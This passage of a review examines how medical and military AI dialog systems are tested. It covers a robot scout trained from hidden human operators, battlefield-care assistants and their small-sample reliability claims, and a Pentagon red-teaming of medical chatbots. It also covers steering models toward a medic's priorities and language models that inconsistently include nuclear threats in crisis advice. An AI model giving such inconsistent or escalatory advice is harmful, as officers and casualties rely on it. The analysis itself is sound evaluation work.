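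Another design lets AMIE collect the history but not give the patient medical advice. AMIE sends its diagnosis and plan to a physician, who decides what to tell the patient. In simulated consultations, this version gave the physician better material than human clinicians did. The physician can correct a wrong conclusion but may not notice a question that AMIE never asked. In the Boston study, clinicians said in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had not had a chance to review the transcript or summary before the appointment.

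Calling a physician only when the chatbot is unsure would be cheaper, but confidence may be a poor signal of which patients a physician needs to see. Brodeur and colleagues examined AMIE's internal records and found that its confidence rose as the conversation went on, whether or not its final list of diagnoses was right. Neither its stated confidence nor the entropy of its possible diagnoses was associated with accuracy. These findings may not apply to other systems.

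## Military dialog systems and how they have been tested

Military designers often have to plan for users with a weak radio link and no expert nearby, whereas the Boston patients had a physician watching and an appointment soon afterwards. They have also published much less than medical designers about how well their systems work. In the best-documented example, the US Army Research Laboratory and its partners trained a robot scout's dialog policy by imitation.

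### Learning from hidden operators

The robot is a small four-wheeled vehicle with a camera and a laser scanner. A person called the Commander sits at a distant workstation and gives it spoken instructions for exploring a house, counting doorways and looking for shovels and shoes. The researchers assumed the connection would be too weak for live video, so the Commander sees only a rough map, text messages from the robot and still photos on request.

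No robot could hold such conversations yet, so the researchers simulated one that could. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) explains that two hidden people ran the robot, which Commanders believed was autonomous. A dialog operator listened to each instruction and decided whether to pass it on, ask a question or report a problem. A driver steered the robot with a joystick and never spoke to the Commander.

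In one conversation, a Commander told the robot to continue down the hallway underneath the overhead light. The robot had moved since its last photo, and the light was no longer in view. After 45 seconds, the dialog operator replied that the robot could not see a light and offered a new photo. The Commander accepted and gave a new instruction with a red bucket as the landmark. A learned policy would need to learn from the examples when to report a problem like this instead of carrying out the instruction, which could have sent the robot the wrong way.

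*SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) contains 278 of these dialogs with 93 Commanders. Each lasted about 20 minutes. In the first experiment, the dialog operator typed every message, and in the second, clicked buttons with prepared messages. The third experiment used a simulated robot and house. In the fourth, a program trained on data from the first two replaced the dialog operator.

### How the program picks a reply

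Gervits, Leuski and colleagues, in *A Classification-Based Approach to Automating Human-Robot Dialogue*, describe how the program works:

1. It takes the text of a new instruction and uses the recorded dialogs to estimate how likely each word is to appear in the operator's reply.
2. It compares this estimate with every stored reply and gives each one a similarity score.
3. If any score is above a threshold, it sends the reply with the highest score. Commands for the robot go to the driver, while the Commander sees a message such as "Moving".
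4. If no score is above the threshold, it asks the Commander to repeat or rephrase the instruction.

The program can ask for clarification in two ways. Operators who heard "Move forward" asked how far, so the program learned to reply with that question. When an instruction is unlike any in the training data, a handwritten rule makes the program ask the speaker to rephrase it. Asking before moving is important on a slow link, because a robot that keeps moving until it is told to stop may go too far.

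Gervits and colleagues tested the program on 183 instructions from three dialogs in the third experiment. The best version, trained on fewer than 1,000 instructions, chose the operator's own reply 75 percent of the time. The researchers then sorted its 45 misses by how much they would matter:

| Kind of miss | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect as the right reply | 8 | "Rotate 180" instead of "turn 180" |
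| Slightly different | 15 | Told to go west five feet, it chose 10 feet |
| Depends on the situation | 14 | Told to go to a plant, it chose one in another room |
| Wrong | 7 | Told to go back to the table, it chose the starting point |
| No reply above the threshold | 1 | It asked the Commander to rephrase |

The handwritten rule caught only one of the 45 misses. A higher threshold would catch more of them, but the program would also question more instructions it had matched correctly.

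Seven of the 183 replies were wrong, or 3.8 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent. Each test dialog contained about 61 instructions, so a rate of 3.8 percent means more than two wrong replies per dialog. The "slightly different" replies may matter too, because moving 10 feet instead of five can cause harm in some places, such as at the top of a staircase.

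The program also lacked the live video that the operators could watch, and it chose its reply from the latest instruction alone. Before training, Gervits and colleagues removed the 31 percent of the 2,418 recorded pairs in which the reply was missing, irrelevant or made sense only with outside context. The words "go to plant" don't identify which plant is meant, so more recordings of the same kind would not help. The researchers proposed tracking the robot's location instead.

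In *ScoutBot*, Lukin, Gervits and colleagues (2018) describe a version that drives a simulated robot without a human driver. It chose the right reply 86 percent of the time on a held-out test set. The robot's movements come from a fixed list, with distances of 1 to 10 feet and turns of 45, 90, 180 or 360 degrees. This makes the robot easier to control, but the system did not yet support collision avoidance, so even a correctly interpreted command could make the robot hit a wall.

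### The experiment without a dialog operator

In the fourth SCOUT experiment, the program talked to the Commanders, but a person still drove the robot. The Commanders' speech now went through a speech recognizer with a word error rate of 25 percent, which once transcribed "turn right 45 degrees" as "turn right for you to grieve". If errors were independent, 58 percent of three-word instructions would contain at least one, and fewer would if errors cluster. The 75 percent accuracy does not reflect these errors, because people had transcribed the test instructions by hand.

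The table compares 30 dialogs from each experiment.

| | Typed replies | Buttons | Buttons, simulated robot | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words sent to Commanders | 5,550 | 10,923 | 10,485 | 24,253 |
| Words spoken by Commanders | 9,883 | 10,923 | 11,453 | 10,633 |
| Different words Commanders used | 738 | 661 | 675 | 320 |

Lukin and colleagues suspect that miscommunication increased. The Commanders spoke about as much as before but used half as many different words, perhaps because they kept to phrases that worked. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because word counts don't measure how often the robot did the wrong thing. A program may also send more routine status messages than a busy person would. Messages passed to the driver rose too, from 1,688 to 2,061, so the conversations did not stall.

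If Commanders did simplify their speech, that would further limit what a policy can learn from staged dialogs. People speak differently to a skilled hidden operator than to a program that often misunderstands them, so a policy trained on conversations with the operator will encounter states that are missing from its training examples.

The Army Research Laboratory's *Army research enables conversational AI between Soldiers, robots* (July 2020) announced a related prototype called JUDI, whose classifier learned from the same kind of data. The laboratory planned to test JUDI on physical robots that September and then add it to software the Army uses to develop robotic combat vehicles. The announcement gives no error rates.

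### Battlefield care from flowcharts

Soldiers without medical training sometimes have to look after a wounded comrade for hours. In 2023, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) described CPG-AI, a prototype assistant for these soldiers. It combines a language model with two kinds of written guidance, according to APL's *Designing Conversational AI to Provide Medical Assistance on the Battlefield*.

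The first is a set of flowcharts from Tactical Combat Casualty Care, the US military's guidelines for treating the wounded on the battlefield. The team converted them into a form that a program can follow. The second is a collection of more than 30 clinical guidelines on problems such as burns and blunt trauma, which the model uses as text. The model infers the casualty's condition from what the soldier writes, guides the soldier through the right flowchart, and answers questions while keeping track of the current step.

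This design resembles TriageMD, the flowchart system for patients at home, and can fail in the same ways. For example, if the soldier reports that the bleeding has stopped when the blood is only soaking into a jacket, the program will follow the wrong branch.

APL's announcement gives no test results, so it doesn't show how well the flowcharts kept the model to the protocol. The project's leader, Sam Barham, said the prototype is "not battle-ready by any means". In the next phase, the team would add more conditions, write better prompts and improve how the model finds information in the guidelines. The announcement gives no date for issuing the system to soldiers.

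### Field Care GPT and 14 questions

A more recent system, Field Care GPT, comes from a University of Pittsburgh project. Tran (2026) presented it on August 5, 2026, in *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments*. It runs on a laptop without an internet connection and draws on 29 selected works of military medical literature. The designers intended it for soldiers who can't evacuate the wounded because of drones and can't use a radio because the enemy might locate it. The project's stakeholders wanted a "90% solution".

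In a pilot test, six referees with backgrounds in military or emergency care judged the system's answers to 14 questions about injuries such as burns, crushed limbs and smoke inhalation. On average they found 95.2 percent of the answers acceptable, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points between referees. If all six judged all 14 answers, 80 of the 84 judgments were acceptances. The average and standard deviation then imply that four referees accepted every answer and the other two rejected two each.

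Tran concludes that the pilot exceeded the 90 percent goal on average. But the 84 judgments concern only 14 answers, and asking more referees about the same answers reveals little about how the system would handle new questions. Even if every referee had accepted every answer, the zero-failure bound on reliability would be only about 81 percent at 95 percent confidence, since 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05. If the two critical referees objected to the same two answers, and those count as failures, the lower bound falls to about 61 percent.

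The referees suggested rewording two answers and reordering some of the advice. These objections may not have been serious, but order can be critical in trauma care, where a medic has to stop heavy bleeding before treating a burn.

The developers would need 29 acceptable answers in a row, or a longer test that allowed some failures, to support a claim that 90 percent of answers are acceptable. They had begun a formal study with 200 prompts, but Tran's presentation gives no results from it. That study could support the 90 percent claim with up to 12 failures, or a claim of about 98.5 percent with none. It would be far too small to rule out an error that kills one casualty in a thousand.

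The presentation also describes two informal trials during training courses for police and other first responders in California. In one, the system ran alongside responders who were practicing an evacuation without cell coverage. It gave no inappropriate answers, and every answer arrived within 60 seconds. In the other, on the care of injured police dogs, its accuracy was 100 percent. The presentation does not give the number of questions in either trial, so neither result can be used to estimate reliability.

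Referees in the pilot also read a single prompt and response rather than a conversation, so nobody measured whether a frightened soldier would describe the wound correctly or follow the advice. In the British experiment with the general public, most failures happened at those two points. Speed also matters more in a conversation. The average response took 48 seconds, so five exchanges would take about four minutes, long enough for severe bleeding to kill someone.

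### Why 800 findings are not a failure rate

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office worked with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence to red-team three well-known language models, which means asking people to look for flaws in them. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts took part, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*. They used fictional cases to test the models as medical advice chatbots and as tools for summarizing clinical notes, and reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

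This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations the participants held. There were about 0.4 findings per conversation if each participant held 10 (about 2,000 conversations in total), but only 0.04 if each held 100. Several people may also have reported the same flaw, and a single conversation may have produced several findings. Findings could also differ in severity, since a misleading drug dose and a clumsy summary could each count as one.

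Even if the number of conversations were known, it would not give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the participants were trying to make the models fail. The total also doesn't show how the three models compare, or how the advice chatbot compares with the summarizing tool. The office plans to turn the results into benchmark datasets. It could then run every future system on the same cases and calculate the share that each one gets wrong.

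### Steering a model toward a medic's priorities

Some triage decisions have no agreed right answer, so an error rate makes little sense for them. In the Moment, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, studies such decisions. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) describes two phases, the first on triage in small, isolated units and the second on mass casualties. The program aims to identify what guides a trusted medic's choices and build algorithms that choose the same way. Its models pick from a list of options and do not hold conversations, but a medical dialog policy would face the same choices.

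Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 scenarios that test six attributes. One attribute is "moral desert", the tendency to favor patients who behaved well or who were not to blame for their injuries. Each option in a scenario has a label showing whether it reflects a high or low level of the attribute. To steer a model toward high moral desert, the researchers do the following:

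1. They add a description of high moral desert to the model's instructions and sample five answers.
2. They replace it with a description of low moral desert and sample five more.
3. Each option gains weight when the model picks it under the first description and loses weight when the model picks it under the second.
4. The option with the highest total wins.

For example, suppose a car hits a thief and a bystander who was trying to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. The model picks the bystander in two of five answers under the first description and in none of five under the second, and picks the thief in the rest. With equal weights, the bystander scores 2 − 0 = 2 and the thief scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the system treats the bystander first. The model picked the thief more often under both descriptions, but the bystander wins because the model picked him more often under the first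 description than under the second. Subtracting the second count makes steering stronger, but it can also select an action that the model usually rejects for a good medical reason.

The table shows how often three of the models chose the option with the intended label. The first figure in each cell is for high levels of the attributes and the second is for low levels.

| Model | No steering | Description only | Description and vote |
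|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 49% / 51% | 80% / 76% | 83% / 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% / 46% | 73% / 64% | 81% / 85% |
| Falcon 7B | 61% / 39% | 58% / 39% | 47% / 49% |

Steering clearly worked for the first two models and failed for the third. This comes close to measuring controllability directly, because it shows how predictably a designer can change a decision by changing one setting. Even 85 percent is not high. If errors are independent and a medic sets the system's priorities, ten such decisions will all match the setting only about 20 percent of the time. The researchers had also written the scenarios so that the right label would be obvious to a person.

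These were small models, but Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) found in *ALIGN* that size made little difference. With a description but no vote, four newer models chose the intended option 66 to 75 percent of the time, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than one with 7 billion. The larger version of Kaleido, a model that rates how relevant a value is to each option and whether the option supports it, reached 83 percent. But it scored 50 percent on fairness, the same as guessing, though the dataset has only six fairness scenarios.

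### Trusting a system that shares your priorities

In the Moment also investigates whether medics are more willing to hand decisions to a system that chooses as they would. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical participants, mostly combat medics. It measured four attributes: favoring patients who were not to blame, favoring members of one's own unit, protecting oneself, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with current ones.

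The participants first made triage decisions themselves. They then saw the decisions of several AI systems, some steered toward priorities like theirs and some toward very different ones, and rated how much they trusted each. Trust was higher when the priorities matched, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity explained roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a matching system and an unsteered one, they chose the matching system 85 percent of the time. A modest difference in trust can thus produce a large majority in a forced choice.

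British scientists ran similar trials with DARPA's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the researchers measured each participant's priorities in desktop and virtual reality scenarios. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities were similar to or different from their own, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. This kept opinions about AI from distorting the comparison, but it also meant the trial measured willingness to delegate to a like-minded medic who, as far as participants knew, might be human. People who know the medic is a machine may decide differently. Dstl's account gives no numerical results.

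Neither study measured reliability. The scenarios list each patient's injuries, so a medic can't learn from them how often a system overlooks one. Suppose one system shares the medic's priorities but overlooks internal bleeding in 10 percent of casualties, while another has different priorities but overlooks it in 2 percent. The medic might well prefer the first. Greater trust could then make matters worse, because a medic who delegates more readily will probably check less and catch fewer mistakes in time.

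Matching a medic's priorities is not always desirable either. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded receive treatment. A system that copied a medic's preference for members of his own unit could therefore break the law of war with every casualty it assessed. Designers would need to fix some priorities in advance and let users adjust only the rest.

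### Asking the same question again

Researchers can check whether a system decides consistently even when a decision has no agreed right answer. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five language models on an invented crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, asking each for advice to the president. The researchers sampled 20 answers at a time and scored how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a check on other texts, replacing words with synonyms gave a score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a real difference.

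All five models exceeded that level. In one pair of answers from GPT-4, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second advised spending $200 million on automated defenses and letting sailors use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. The four OpenAI models still gave differing answers when the researchers greatly reduced the randomness in word choice, and when they removed it but reworded the question without changing its meaning.

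One weakness of the score is that two answers can recommend different but compatible steps. A president could withdraw the destroyer and also buy the defenses. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used them to test eight models on 151 scenarios. They varied details, such as which country the model was advising, and asked each resulting question five times. In scenarios about escalation, the options ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

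| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

A nuclear option here means either threatening to use nuclear weapons or using them. Recommendations to use them made up less than 2 percent of any model's answers.

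The 43 percent looks worse than it is, since a model that gave its usual answer 84 percent of the time on every question would give it in all five runs only about 42 percent of the time. The researchers also shuffled the options before each run, so some of the variation may come from their order. The 24 percent is more worrying, because an officer who asked only once would not know that the next run might have left out the nuclear threat or added one. For DeepSeek, 78 percent of the nuclear answers came from questions on which some runs included a nuclear threat and others did not.

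Consistent answers can still be bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, and they did not put the same questions to human experts, who might disagree with one another just as often. The models also did not hold a conversation, so they could not ask for missing facts before giving advice.

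In a game with several moves, a language model's moves can vary more than the outcome. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes 60 runs of a game based on the Cuban Missile Crisis in which a language model played the roles. Of these, 56 ended in de-escalation, although the moves often differed from the historical ones. Among the runs with four moves, the third move matched the historical one in only 35 percent. The model had probably been trained on accounts of how the real crisis ended, so the result provides little evidence about how a new crisis would end.

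### What the public record leaves out

Militaries already use systems like these more widely than the published tests suggest. According to *MA-Bench* (2026), the US Defense Department has moved from studying generative AI to piloting it in operational and administrative work, but how to evaluate it "remains an open question". Most of the military planning research the paper reviews examines how models behave, such as whether they escalate a crisis, rather than whether their plans are competent.

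Outsiders can't fill this gap because they don't have the results. After the medical red-teaming exercise, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the findings included demographic biases but would share little more about them. The names of the three models were also concealed, so a hospital that uses one of them can't find out whether military clinicians discovered a flaw that affects its patients. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which phrases confuse a robot or a medical assistant could use them. But a developer can also publish a successful pilot and keep a failed one private, so the published results may be better than typical ones.

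None of the systems in this section is publicly described as a fielded military dialog policy trained by reinforcement learning. ScoutBot and JUDI learned from human operators, CPG-AI relies on prompts and flowcharts, Field Care GPT draws on selected medical texts, and the steering methods of Hu and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer. It describes a language model that researchers at two South Korean universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems fine-tuned on military doctrine and news, then trained on preferences between answers. But it is a research model, and their benchmark tests its knowledge and reasoning, not its decisions in a conversation.

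Commercial language models are a partial exception, because their developers usually train them partly by reinforcement learning. A military unit that adopts one also adopts a policy shaped by rewards the developer chose for other purposes. A military could also have trained its own dialog policy without announcing it. There are no public measurements of whether such training has made a military system ask fewer questions before it acts, as it did in some of the simulated clinics.
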